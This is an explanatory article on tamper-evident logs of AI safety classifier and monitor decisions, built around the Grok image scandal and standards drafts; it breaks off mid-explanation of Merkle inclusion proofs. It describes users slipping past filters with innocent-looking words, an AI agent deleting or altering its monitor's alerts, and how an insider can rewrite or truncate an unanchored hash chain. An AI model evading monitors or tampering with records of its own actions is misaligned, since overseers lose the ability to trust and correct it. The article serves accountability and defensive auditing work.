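# Tamper-evident logs of AI safety classifier and monitor decisions

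## What safety classifiers decide, and why outsiders cannot check the record

A tamper-evident log of AI safety decisions is a running record of what the safety systems around an AI model decided about each request. Someone can still change an entry later, but others can detect the change. Most of the decisions come from safety classifiers, which are models or rules that score a request, a response or an action against a safety policy. Others come from monitor models, which read longer stretches of another model's activity and raise alerts. The operator, the company that runs the AI service, also runs these systems and normally holds the only record of what they did. Engineers have used the underlying cryptography since the early 2010s in Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that expose wrongly issued website certificates.

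### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), became a concrete example of the problem in the winter of 2025–26. Users of the social network X, which belongs to a sister company, could tag the @Grok account under a post and have it publish an edited picture in the thread. Just before Christmas, xAI also put an "Edit Image" button on pictures across X, including other people's. Within days, users were asking Grok to undress real women and children. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a statistical model to estimate that there were about three million sexualised images, more than 23,000 of them showing children.

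The companies said little publicly about their safeguards. On 2 January the Grok account admitted lapses in a post that said "xAI has safeguards" and that improvements were under way, according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) reports that on 14 January X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the account from editing pictures to show real people in bikinis and similar clothing. A fuller list appears in the findings of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), where xAI described filters on inputs and outputs, including classifiers that look for words such as "child", along with content moderation and lists of known abuse images. All of this was in place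 before the scandal, but users got round it with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

Outsiders could check some of what happened, because @Grok posts in public. AI Forensics, a non-profit organisation in Paris, examined more than 20,000 images from the last week of December and found people in minimal attire in over half of them. The share had fallen to close to 10% in its sample from mid-January.

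Grok's private output is much harder to establish. xAI told the Canadian regulator that on 14 January it had extended its block on sexualised deepfakes to private uses of Grok. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a test that Reuters reporters began the same day. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating edits, telling Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. The new filter may not have been running, or it may have scored these pictures as acceptable, since the reporters asked for neither full nudity nor explicit acts. Nobody outside the company can tell which, and neither X nor xAI answered when the reporters asked what had changed between the two rounds. When Grok did not comply, the reason was often unclear.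 Sometimes it gave no reply, a generic error or a picture of somebody else, and it returned a message describing the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

Regulators learned more than reporters did, though unevenly. X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI had no reliable way to produce such a count for its standalone app. X also said that its measures had cut violations by about half, but the office pointed out that it was unclear what total had halved. The office took no position on the number of images, and in June 2026 it concluded that the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* noted that the office cannot force the companies to do anything. They refused to suspend the image tool but promised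 quarterly reports and outside audits.

In January, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had to ask xAI what steps it was taking to protect users. It then used formal powers to collect a large amount of evidence from X, including on how X handled user reports, but had still reached no finding by October. Its investigation did not cover the standalone Grok app because of gaps in how British law applies to chatbots. The European Commission also has an open investigation, and has X's own annual risk reports to work from. None of the three reports assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material on X a "low risk item".

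The Canadian findings are about consent, weak safeguards and missing figures, and none of this is evidence that anyone doctored a record. But they show how little information outsiders have about what a service's filters decided, as opposed to what the service published.

### One request through the safety stack

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague and asks an image service to show her dressed in dental floss. In a full production stack, several systems can flag or block the request.

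An input classifier scores the request first. It might give a score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the operator's refusal threshold of 0.8. "Floss" is not a suspicious word, so the request goes through to the model. The model's training may lead it to decline, but suppose it generates the picture. An output classifier then scores the picture 0.94 before the user sees it, and the service withholds the picture and shows an error message.

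Over the next ten minutes the user tries a dozen other wordings. Each looks harmless by itself, but a monitor model that reads the whole session can detect the pattern and send an alert to a queue for human review. The reviewer may dismiss the alert, suspend the account or report the user to the police. The same layers apply to the actions of an AI agent, which uses software tools as well as answering questions. A classifier can score a command before it runs, and a monitor can read the sequence of commands afterwards. Operators differ in which layers they have. In its description to the Canadian regulator, xAI mentions filters, moderation, real-time monitoring and "sweeps" of existing content.

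Safety classifiers and monitors usually make one of four decisions about a request. They can flag it, marking it for attention while it continues; block it, stopping it or withholding the result; escalate it to a stronger check, a human reviewer or an outside authority; or let it through. Letting a request through is by far the most common decision in an ordinary service, and it leaves no visible sign. It was also the decision that mattered in the Grok affair, where a record of blocks alone would have looked reassuring throughout.

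Grok's 4.4 million images in nine days come to about 490,000 a day, or between five and six every second, and each of them got past whatever checks were running. Public posts don't show how many requests the filters stopped in the same period, so outsiders can't calculate a block rate unless the operator supplies that number. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If a monitor had sent that team one image in a thousand, the team would have had nearly 500 cases to review each day.

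The record of a single request can contain four or five decisions, made by different systems using thresholds that the operator can change at any time. Anyone who later wants to know why the floss picture did or did not appear has to rely on entries in the operator's own database.

### Hashes and signatures

Two standard tools make it possible to notice when someone has changed such an entry.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed, public formula computes from any piece of data. One widely used formula, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, however long the input. The hash of "Hello World" begins a591a6d4, while the hash of "Hello World!" is entirely different and begins 7f83b165. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. The only way to recover a text from its hash is to guess the text and check, which works when the text is short or predictable.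 *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for logging AI refusals, based on SCITT, a framework of internet standards for signed statements in public logs. The hash of the hidden prompt in the paper's sample entry begins 7f83b165, so a reader could discover by guessing that the prompt is "Hello World!".

(The lists of known abuse images that xAI mentioned are also "hash lists", but they do a different job. They help a service recognise copies of a known picture, often with looser fingerprints that survive resizing.)

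A log entry might read "request 4711, output classifier, score 0.41, allow". The operator computes the entry's hash and gives it to an outside party the same day. Months later, during an investigation, somebody edits the entry to "score 0.94, block". The outside party recomputes the hash from the edited entry, gets a different result, and knows that the entry has changed, though not who changed it. This check fails if the hash is stored only in the same database as the entry, because whoever edits the entry can also recompute and replace the hash.

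A digital signature ties a record to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash of the record to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. An intruder without the private key cannot forge an entry. The operator has the key and can sign a new version at any time, but it cannot deny signing the old version if someone else has kept a copy.

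Both tools protect a record whether or not it is correct. Kamimura acknowledges that a logged refusal shows that the system reported a refusal at a certain time, but not whether the refusal was right.

### Who might alter the record

How much tamper-evident logging an operator needs depends on who might tamper with the records. Ordinary access controls, such as permissions, separate accounts and storage that prevents overwriting, already solve much of the problem.

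Copying alerts to a separate system works best against intruders. Someone who has stolen a customer's login and used the model to write malware has a reason to delete the monitor's alerts. If the service immediately copies each alert to a second system, using credentials the stolen account lacks, the intruder will usually fail to erase the record. To succeed, the intruder would need an administrator's account on that second system.

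Employees are harder to guard against because some of them need access to the logs to do their jobs. Some may also have a reason to alter the record, such as an engineer who lowered a threshold the week before harmful images got out, or a reviewer who approved a case that ended badly. Companies can separate the people who tune classifiers from the people who run the log store, and require two people to approve any deletion, but the few administrators who control the store could still tamper with it. A hash of the log held by someone else is more useful against them than another permission setting.

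An AI agent may also have access to the logs of its own behaviour, for instance when it has broad permissions on the machine where its monitor writes alerts. It could damage those logs without being hostile. An agent told to free up disk space could delete a directory of old alerts as clutter, and one that pursues a task too single-mindedly could remove an entry that would have stopped it. The operator should apply the ordinary remedy of denying the agent write access it does not need, and the monitor should write to a place the agent cannot reach. This is less effective when agents administer servers or write the logging software, since a flaw in that software could drop or change entries without anyone touching the stored logs.

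The operator sets the access controls, so it can also lift them. If it is under investigation, it has the usual corporate motives to do so, which are avoiding fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Even without forging records, a company can come to judge its own conduct much more favorably than an outsider would. In its updated privacy assessment, X presented the December incident as proof that its incident response protocol was effective. The Canadian regulator examined the same events, found that the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical measures, and called the response insufficient.

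The legal tool for this situation is the preservation order. In January the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, extending an earlier order, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* described it as a preventive step to ensure the Commission could access the documents if needed. Such an order makes deletion risky, but it does not enable the Commission to detect a careful edit or recover decisions that nobody recorded.

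Cryptographic logging is aimed mainly at this last gap between what an operator may do and what others can detect, and it closes only part of it. Kamimura assumes a partially trusted AI system that is expected to log events but may have bugs or come under an attacker's control. The proposal does not protect against a system that bypasses logging entirely, or against an operator that colludes with whoever keeps the log.

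Suppose xAI had kept a log of this kind in December 2025 and a regulator had opened it in March. Hashes held by outsiders could show whether any record had been changed in between. To check whether any had been left out, the regulator could compare the @Grok entries with millions of public posts, but it would have nothing to compare the private app's entries with. The hashes would not show whether the classifier really ran on a given picture and gave the recorded score, because an entry can be false when the system writes it. Access is also a problem, because the entries concern real users and the people in their photographs, some of them children. The regulator with the strongest interest in the private app may, like Ofcom, have no power to ask for its entries.

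## What a single decision record contains

A regulator can learn from a log only what its entries record, so someone has to choose the fields in advance. Kamimura proposes a full set of fields for logging AI refusals and gives the Grok affair as the reason for the proposal.

The proposal is so far only an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Kamimura submitted it as an individual, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Version 04, dated 24 October 2026, expires in April 2027. The SCITT framework it builds on is further along, since the IETF published its architecture in June 2026. Kamimura's group, the VeritasChain Standards Organization, has published trial software but has not assessed it against the draft, and Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of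 the refusal format. No court, regulator or auditor has yet accepted a set of these records as evidence.

### Four kinds of entry

The format splits each decision into two entries. The service writes an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. Later it writes a DENY if it refused the request, a GENERATE if it produced the content, or an ERROR if something broke.

| Entry | Required fields | Optional fields |
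|---|---|---|
| All four | event type, event ID, timestamp, issuer | none |
| ATTEMPT | prompt hash, input type | hashes of uploaded files, session ID, hashed user identity, model ID, policy ID |
| DENY | ID of the ATTEMPT | risk category, risk score, refusal reason, human override |
| GENERATE | ID of the ATTEMPT | output hash |
| ERROR | ID of the ATTEMPT | error code, error message |

The issuer is the AI system that created the entry. Kamimura recommends an event ID format that begins with the time, so that entries sort in the order the system wrote them.

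The ATTEMPT contains a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt itself. The service must not store prompts in the log, because the log would then become a collection of harmful requests. The input type is text, image, text with image, audio, video or "multimodal". A session ID lets an auditor connect rewordings of the same request. The model ID identifies the model that handles the request, such as the image generator, but no field identifies the classifier.

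A DENY can include a risk category, and operators may use their own list of categories. Kamimura suggests eleven, mostly suited to image services, including child abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery, extreme violence, and imitation of an artist's style. A request for help with malware would have to go under "other". The risk score runs from 0 to 1. The refusal reason is a short text that should not quote the prompt. The yes-or-no field "human override" has a misleading name. Kamimura defines it as the involvement of a human reviewer, so a "yes" could mean that the reviewer overruled the classifier or agreed with it.

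An ERROR means a technical failure. Reuters' reporters could not tell whether Grok's generic error messages were technical failures or disguised refusals, and an accurately kept log in this format would show which they were.

The GENERATE entry contains the least information and has no field for a score or a category. Grok's account could have produced millions of valid GENERATE entries without a single classifier score. Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (2026), an earlier version of the draft, explains that the emphasis is on refusals because they leave nothing behind, whereas generated content can already be observed. This is reasonable for pictures that @Grok posts in public, but much less so for the private app, where outsiders see neither the picture nor the decision to allow it.

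Every descriptive field in a DENY record is optional, so a valid record may show only that some system refused a request with a certain hash at a certain time.

### One refusal, from request to record

Take the request to show a colleague dressed in dental floss. The service hashes the prompt and the photograph, writes the ATTEMPT and signs it. Then the classifiers run. When one of them blocks the request, the service writes and signs a DENY that points back to the ATTEMPT. With the sample values from Kamimura's appendix, slightly shortened, the pair looks like this:

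| Field | ATTEMPT | DENY |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | …0001 | …0002 |
| Time | 14:03:45 | 14:03:46 |
| Prompt hash | 7f83b165… | |
| Input type | text+image | |
| Model ID | img-gen-v4.2.1 | |
| Policy ID | content-safety-v2 | |
| ID of the ATTEMPT | | …0001 |
| Risk category | | NCII_RISK (non-consensual intimate imagery) |
| Risk score | | 0.94 |

An auditor checks both signatures, confirms that the DENY points to the right ATTEMPT, and makes sure that the refusal does not predate the request.

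The hashes in the sample are placeholders. The one for the uploaded picture is the hash of the word "test", and the one for the user is the hash of an empty input. Both have the correct form. If a bug stopped a real service from passing the user's identity to its logging software, every ATTEMPT would contain the same empty-input hash, and a check that only tested whether the field was filled would pass them all.

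The floss request also fits the format poorly, because two classifiers scored it and a DENY entry has room for only one score. The entry records the output classifier's 0.94 and omits the input classifier's 0.3, which is the better evidence of a weak input filter. Nothing in the DENY entry identifies the picture that scored 0.94, because the output hash belongs to the GENERATE entry. Even the outcome is debatable. DENY seems the natural choice because the user never received the picture, but an operator could argue for GENERATE because the model did produce one.

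### Flags, human review and reversals

When a classifier flags a request but the service still answers it, the log records an ordinary GENERATE and the flag is lost. Kamimura's sample refusal from January had a reference to an escalation record and a "model decision" field, whose possible values included "warn", "escalate" and "quarantine". Version 04 defines neither the reference nor the field.

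CAP-SRP, VeritasChain's own companion specification, has event types that the internet draft lacks. A March 2026 post about version 1.1, *100 Charges, Zero AI Logs*, describes separate events for content delivered with a warning, requests sent to a human, and content held back after generation. The internet draft allows only its four event types, so an operator that follows it has to record this information elsewhere.

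An operator can record a classifier or monitor decision in extension fields. The draft's formal grammar allows any number of named fields, with any kind of value, in any entry. For a flagged answer, the operator could log a GENERATE entry with added fields for the decision ("flag"), the score and the category. Software that does not recognise these fields can ignore them.

Human review is harder to record. If the service holds the request until a reviewer decides, Kamimura allows the outcome to be logged late. The eventual DENY or GENERATE could include extra fields for when the case went to review, who handled it and when they decided. Until then, the log contains an ATTEMPT with no outcome, which looks the same as a lost entry. The service cannot note the escalation in the ATTEMPT because it writes that entry before any classifier runs. CAP-SRP avoids this ambiguity by recording the escalation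 immediately, and it treats a case still unresolved after 72 hours as a violation.

A useful review entry would also identify the reviewer. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes a sample approval that names the human analyst, the AI agent whose action needed approval, and the policy with its version number. It carries the signatures of the person who acted and two record-keeping roles. If reviewers hold their own signing keys, the operator can't easily attribute a decision to someone who never made it.

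Suppose the user then appeals the block, and a reviewer finds that the woman in the photograph is the user herself and releases the picture. The log already has a DENY for this request. Adding a GENERATE for the same ATTEMPT would break the rule of one outcome per ATTEMPT, and Kamimura treats that as a data integrity failure. Editing the DENY instead would be the kind of change the log is supposed to expose.

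*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes leaving the sealed record unchanged and adding a new one that cites its ID. In this example, the new record would cite DENY …0002 and give the reviewer, the time, the reason and the new decision. It would be a separate kind of signed statement in the same log, outside Kamimura's four types. An operator that wanted to use only those four types could write a new ATTEMPT, with an extension field pointing to the old refusal, followed by a GENERATE. That sequence would be valid, but it would record a request that no user made and inflate the total number of attempts.

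The sample code for CAP-SRP stores each escalation with an empty field to be filled in once the reviewer has decided. The entry's hash covers that field, so filling it in changes the hash, and the code's own integrity check would then report the entry as altered. The demonstration in the post includes no escalation, so the fault does not show up there.

Monitor alerts also need linked records, because one alert may concern a dozen requests, while each of Kamimura's outcomes refers to a single ATTEMPT. CAP-SRP's entry for account actions, which covers suspensions, bans and reinstatements, is closer to what is needed because it lists all the events that led to the action. It also records whether anyone considered telling the police.

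Kamimura's draft covers only requests for content, not the actions of AI agents. For agents, it refers readers to another draft, Sabey's *Refusal Transparency* (2026), which defines a format for reporting what happens when testers try forbidden actions on a system built to govern agents. Each signed report contains the exact error the system returned and a complete list of the events it logged during the attempt, so a reader can confirm that the forbidden event is absent. Reports also include attacks that succeed. But these are staged tests, and Sabey's format has no entry for a command that a classifier blocked during a customer's real session.

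Extension fields can therefore hold most of what an investigator would want, apart from reversals, alerts and agent actions. But the fields are optional, and their names aren't standardized. An operator that adds none still conforms to the draft, and one operator might write "flag" where another writes "review-level 2". Records would be comparable only if a regulator, an industry body or a later version of the draft standardized the names and made the fields compulsory.

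### Why a score needs its threshold

Suppose an output classifier scores a picture 0.79 and the service delivers it. If the operator blocks at 0.80, the system worked as configured. If the operator blocks at 0.75, the software failed or somebody bypassed it. Kamimura's GENERATE entry would be the same in both cases, and adding the score would not let an auditor tell a permissive setting from a malfunction. Months later, an operator that had used 0.75 could claim the threshold was 0.80, and an operator making the same claim truthfully could not prove it.

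The record should also identify the classifier's version, because retraining changes what a score means. A picture that scores 0.79 under one version might score 0.71 under the next. An operator can reuse a version label for a different version, so the record should include both the label and a hash of the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Reuters' reporters could not find out what had changed at Grok between their two rounds of tests. If the records of their requests had included classifier versions and thresholds, they would have shown whether xAI had replaced the filter, moved the threshold or done neither.

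The record also has to identify the exact policy text, because that text defines what the classifier is supposed to catch. A picture of a real person in a bikini may be acceptable under one wording and forbidden under the next, and somebody can edit the policy without changing a label such as "content-safety-v2". The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) ties each decision to the policy's name, its version and a hash of its exact source. The program makes its decision from that same source, so the software calling it cannot attach the name of one policy to the rules of another.

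Beshane tested the prototype with a single policy made of text-matching rules, where the policy and the program that applies it are practically the same. A trained classifier's weights are separate from the written policy, so the record needs a hash of each. Beshane also acknowledges that the prototype accepts whatever model name and time the calling software supplies, and that a hash of the policy does not prove that the policy ran.

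CAP-SRP gives each policy version its own entry, containing a hash of the text and the date the policy takes effect. An outside timestamp must be no later than that date, so an operator cannot write a stricter policy after a scandal and backdate it. However, only denials refer to this entry, so the record of the picture that passed at 0.79 would have no such reference. Kamimura's draft puts the policy ID in the ATTEMPT, which causes trouble if the policy changes while a case waits three days for review. The outcome should identify the policy the reviewer applied.

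Each decision record should contain the threshold itself rather than a reference to a configuration file. If that file is unprotected, anyone who edits it changes the meaning of thousands of old scores while every signature in the log remains valid. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires the signature to cover the full account of a decision for this reason, and argues that tamper evidence on a summary alone would mean little.

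Operators can fairly object that publishing thresholds would let users tune their requests to stay just below them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes explanations of blocked conversations that omit threshold values. An operator can keep a threshold secret and still let a regulator check it later by using a commitment, a published hash that fixes data without showing it. The operator joins the threshold to a long random number, puts the hash of the two in the record, and later reveals both to the regulator, who recomputes the hash. Without the random number, anyone could try all hundred or so two-digit thresholds and find the match.

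For the picture that scored 0.79, a sufficient record might look like the one below. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | Place in Kamimura's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Event type, ID, time, issuer | GENERATE, …0004, 14:10:22, img-gen-prod | required |
| ID of the ATTEMPT | …0003 | required |
| Output hash | c41e… | optional |
| Decision | allow | none |
| Classifier | image-safety 3.2, weights hash 5d0b… | none |
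| Score | 0.79 | optional, in DENY only |
| Threshold | commitment e97a… | none |
| Policy | content-safety-v2, text hash 8b12… | label only, optional, in ATTEMPT |

Recording the decision separately from the score is useful because rounding can make the score misleading. Kamimura's grammar stores scores as 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart in this range, so rounding could move a score very close to the threshold to the wrong side.

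### Who changed the threshold

This record would show that the threshold was 0.80 when the picture went out, but not that it had been 0.75 a week earlier, who raised it, or what reason they gave. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a much wider log that covers a model's whole life, from its training data through testing and release to incidents. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank's investigators need to know which version was running, with which settings, and who had approved it. In many companies that information is scattered across configuration files, code logs and emails.

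The log contains both entries written by software and entries about human decisions. A "ServingConfigChanged" entry records a change to the live system's settings, and a "GuardrailTriggered" entry records that a safety filter has fired. An "Approval" records who authorised a step, with their reasons and any conditions. A "RiskWaiver" permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An "Attestation" is a person's statement that, for instance, testing is complete, and is unrelated to the secure-hardware meaning of the term. All entries share a few fields, including the actor, the model and the deployment, and everything else goes into a free-form "details" field.

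Such a log could record the events that led to the release of the picture that scored 0.79. On Monday, an engineer raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 because the filter is blocking too many swimwear advertisements, and a manager signs a two-week waiver. The picture goes out on Tuesday. If the log contains no waiver or approval, the investigator learns that the company changed the threshold without a recorded waiver or approval. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of their format for high-risk uses could require approval before any deployment, and the same rule could apply to threshold changes.

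A lifecycle log also saves space because the operator can write the threshold, classifier version and policy hash once, in a configuration entry, and cite that entry's hash in each decision record. At Grok's rate during the scandal, one configuration entry would cover about 3.4 million decisions in a week.

By itself, though, Ojewale and colleagues' proposal specifies little about individual classifier decisions. It defines no fields for a score, a threshold or the action taken. The name "GuardrailTriggered" also suggests that the log gets an entry only when a filter fires, which would leave out the requests that the filter let through. The part of their trial software that monitors a live service records the time taken and hashes of each request and response, but no filter verdicts. A separate command-line tool prompts whoever approves a change for a name and a rationale, and the stored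 entry has hashes but no signature from that person.

They also caution that a log of this kind establishes the order of events but leaves people to judge the causes. A threshold change on Monday and a harmful picture on Tuesday may be unrelated. Recording a score for each decision makes causes much easier to judge. If the same classifier was in use throughout, an auditor could count the pictures that scored at least 0.75 but below 0.80 while the waiver was in force, all of which the old setting would have blocked.

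## How linking records exposes later changes

An operator can alter a log of signed decision records and still give an auditor a file in which every signature is valid. The operator can edit a record and re-sign it, or delete one without affecting the signatures on the others. Linking the records makes both changes harder to hide, because each entry then depends on all the entries before it.

### The hash chain

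The simplest way to link records is a hash chain. When the logging software adds a record, it joins the record to the previous entry's hash and hashes the two together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means placing one piece of data directly after another. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses an agreed starting value. In the trial software by Ojewale and colleagues, that value is "GENESIS".

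Take a log with four entries (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | request 4710, score 0.12, allow | h₁ = 5c1e… |
| 2 | request 4711, score 0.94, allow | h₂ = a07b… |
| 3 | request 4712, score 0.33, allow | h₃ = 19d4… |
| 4 | request 4713, score 0.88, block | h₄ = e62f… |

Entry 2 looks bad for the operator because the service released the picture even though the classifier scored it well above the threshold of 0.80. An engineer later changes the score to 0.49.

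A checking program reads the log from the start. It computes h₁ from the starting value and record 1 and gets 5c1e…, which matches the stored hash. It then computes h₂ from 5c1e… and the edited record, gets 7b30… instead of a07b…, and reports a mismatch at entry 2. The engineer could replace the stored h₂ with 7b30…, and entry 2 would pass. But the software originally computed h₃ from a07b…, so the program would report a mismatch at entry 3. Correcting h₃ would move the mismatch to entry 4.

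Ojewale and colleagues' checker reports how many entries it examined and where it found the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising AI agents' actions, gives more detail because each entry also stores a sequence number and the previous entry's hash. Its checker separately reports gaps in the numbering, which suggest deletions; records that no longer match their own hashes, which suggest edits; and entries that point to the wrong predecessor.

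Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a chained log for AI-assisted work by altering it 2,000 times. He edited, swapped or deleted entries, or inserted forged ones, and the checker detected every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from how a chain works, so the test mainly shows that the software has no obvious bug. Detection is least obvious for insertion. A forger can link the new entry correctly to the one before it, but the genuine entry after it still contains the hash of the entry it originally followed.

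A chain needs a single order, which takes care to maintain when several classifiers write at once. If two of them read the same latest hash and each adds an entry after it, the chain splits in two. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026), a logging tool for coding agents, uses a lock so that only one process can write at a time. In a test with 20 simultaneous decisions, it produced one intact chain with all 20 entries.

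### What a bare chain misses

Suppose the engineer leaves entry 2 alone and deletes entry 4. Entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain and contain no trace of a fourth entry, so the checking program reports no fault.

In Zhou's tests, the checker rejected a log in which someone had reversed a decision, but accepted one that was missing its newest entries. A log of 600 entries passed after Zhou cut it to 550, and again after a cut to 350. An auditor who had kept a fingerprint of the first 400 entries would have noticed the cut to 350 but not the cut to 550. This weakness is a problem for safety logs because the newest entries matter most in the first days after an incident.

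The other way to get around a chain is to recompute all of it. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can edit record 2, calculate new values for h₂, h₃ and h₄, and store them. This is quick even for a long log, since Nakrani's library checks 100,000 entries in about 1.2 seconds and recomputing the hashes takes about the same work. Every entry then passes the check. The only trace is that the last hash is no longer e62f…, which reveals the edit only if someone outside the engineer's control has kept the old value.

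*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes this limit in a log of real screening decisions. The software checks plans for editing human DNA, including plans by AI agents, and allows, flags or refuses each one. The same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it. The authors conclude that their chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone who controls the log.

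*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) makes even narrower claims about what its log can show. It describes a design for filtering what an AI assistant can see when a user shares a screen, with a working prototype that runs on synthetic examples. The prototype hides passwords and personal data, decides what the assistant may remember, and records each decision in a SHA-256 chain. Its verify_chain() function detects edits and reordering among the entries that remain, but it doesn't detect entries removed from the end, so an operator could hand over an empty log and it would pass.

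Negi and Beshane therefore do not claim that the audit log is tamper-evident against attackers who can modify it, and they exclude such attackers from their threat model. The same limit applies to any chain whose keeper also holds the only copy. Such a chain protects against mistakes and careless intruders, but it gives an outsider no reason to trust the operator.

### Keys that change after every record

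One remedy is to mix a secret key into the hashes, an option that BioFirewall supports. Someone who can write to the store but lacks the key then cannot recompute the chain. But the machine that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over that machine gets it.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed changing the key after every record. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the details. The logging machine starts with a secret key A₀, and a second, trusted machine keeps a copy. For each record j, the logging machine does the following:

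1. It adds the record to a hash chain, which gives the chain value hⱼ.
2. It uses the current key Aⱼ to compute a tag on hⱼ. Only someone with the key can compute the right tag.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and destroys Aⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after record 100. The intruder finds A₁₀₁ in memory but cannot compute A₁₀₀ from it, because the hash is one-way. Changing record 60 would require new tags from record 60 onwards, and the keys for those tags no longer exist on the machine. The intruder can delete records 91 to 100 but cannot write valid replacements. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₀, so it will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

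A properly finished log also ends with a closing record, so a file that stops at record 90 without one is suspicious. While the log is still open, it has no closing record yet, and a copy cut off at record 90 would still end in a valid tag.

The scheme also encrypts each record with a key derived from Aⱼ, so the intruder cannot read earlier records. Nothing protects later records because, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, a machine under an attacker's control will log whatever the attacker wants. An intruder who arrives during the brief gap in step 3, after the machine has written a record but before it has replaced the key, can also forge that one record.

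This type of log is called forward-secure. It would be useful if an AI agent gained control of the machine where its monitor writes alerts. The agent could not forge alerts from before the takeover or remove them without detection, provided the machine had destroyed the old keys and the agent could not reach the trusted machine.

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme does not stop an operator that keeps the first key, A₀, from changing the log undetected. Either the logging machine generates A₀ and sends it to the trusted machine, or the trusted machine generates it and sends it to the logging machine. In both cases, the logging machine has A₀ at the start, and an AI company runs that machine. If the company keeps a copy, it can compute every later key, change the score in record 2, and produce new hashes and tags that the trusted machine will accept. The protection depends on destroying old keys,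 and no outsider can confirm that a company has destroyed every copy.

Schneier and Kelsey list a computer kept by someone who might want to "rewrite history" among the possible uses of their scheme. The scheme could restrain that person only if something stopped them from reading the key when logging began.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same boundary for their log of AI agents' actions. They also note that Amazon's cloud logging service, CloudTrail, relies on trust in Amazon, which doesn't help when the operator is a party to the dispute.

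Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, make the harsher assumption that the logger can't be trusted at any point. Their conference slides explain that nobody knows when a logger turns bad. In their design, the logger must therefore keep proving its good behaviour to outside auditors, and a tree of hashes makes these proofs efficient enough to repeat.

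### A Merkle tree over eight records

In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. With eight records the tree looks like this:

```
                      root
               /                \
          H1234                  H5678
         /     \                /     \
      H12       H34          H56       H78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
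    L1   L2   L3   L4      L5   L6   L7   L8
```

L3 is the hash of record 3, H34 is the hash of L3 and L4 together, and H1234 is the hash of H12 and H34. An edit to record 2 changes L2 and therefore H12, H1234 and the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of records, and the result is called a tree head.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give exact rules for the tree in the second version of Certificate Transparency:

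- leaf: L3 = H(0x00 || record 3)
- node: H34 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)

Before hashing, the software puts a zero byte in front of a record and a one byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, an attacker could present the pair L3 || L4 as a record, since it would hash to the same value as the node above it.

In RFC 9162, Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's, except when the number of records is not a power of two. Crosby and Wallach leave the unused places empty. RFC 9162 instead splits the list at the largest power of two below its length, so a log of six records has the first four on the left and the last two on the right.

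### Proving that a record is in the log

Suppose a user complains about the decision in record 3, and an auditor already has the tree head. The auditor wants to know whether the record the operator now produces is the one in the log. The operator has to supply an inclusion proof, which contains the hashes the auditor needs to compute the root from record 3.

To find them, the operator keeps halving the list and notes the hash of the half that does not contain record 3:

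- Records 1 to 8 split into 1–4 and 5–8. Record 3 is on the left, so the proof needs H5678.
- Records 1 to 4 split into 1–2 and 3–4. Record 3 is on the right, so the proof needs H12.
- Records 3 and 4 split into single records, so the proof needs L4.

The auditor receives record 3 and these three hashes, then works upwards:

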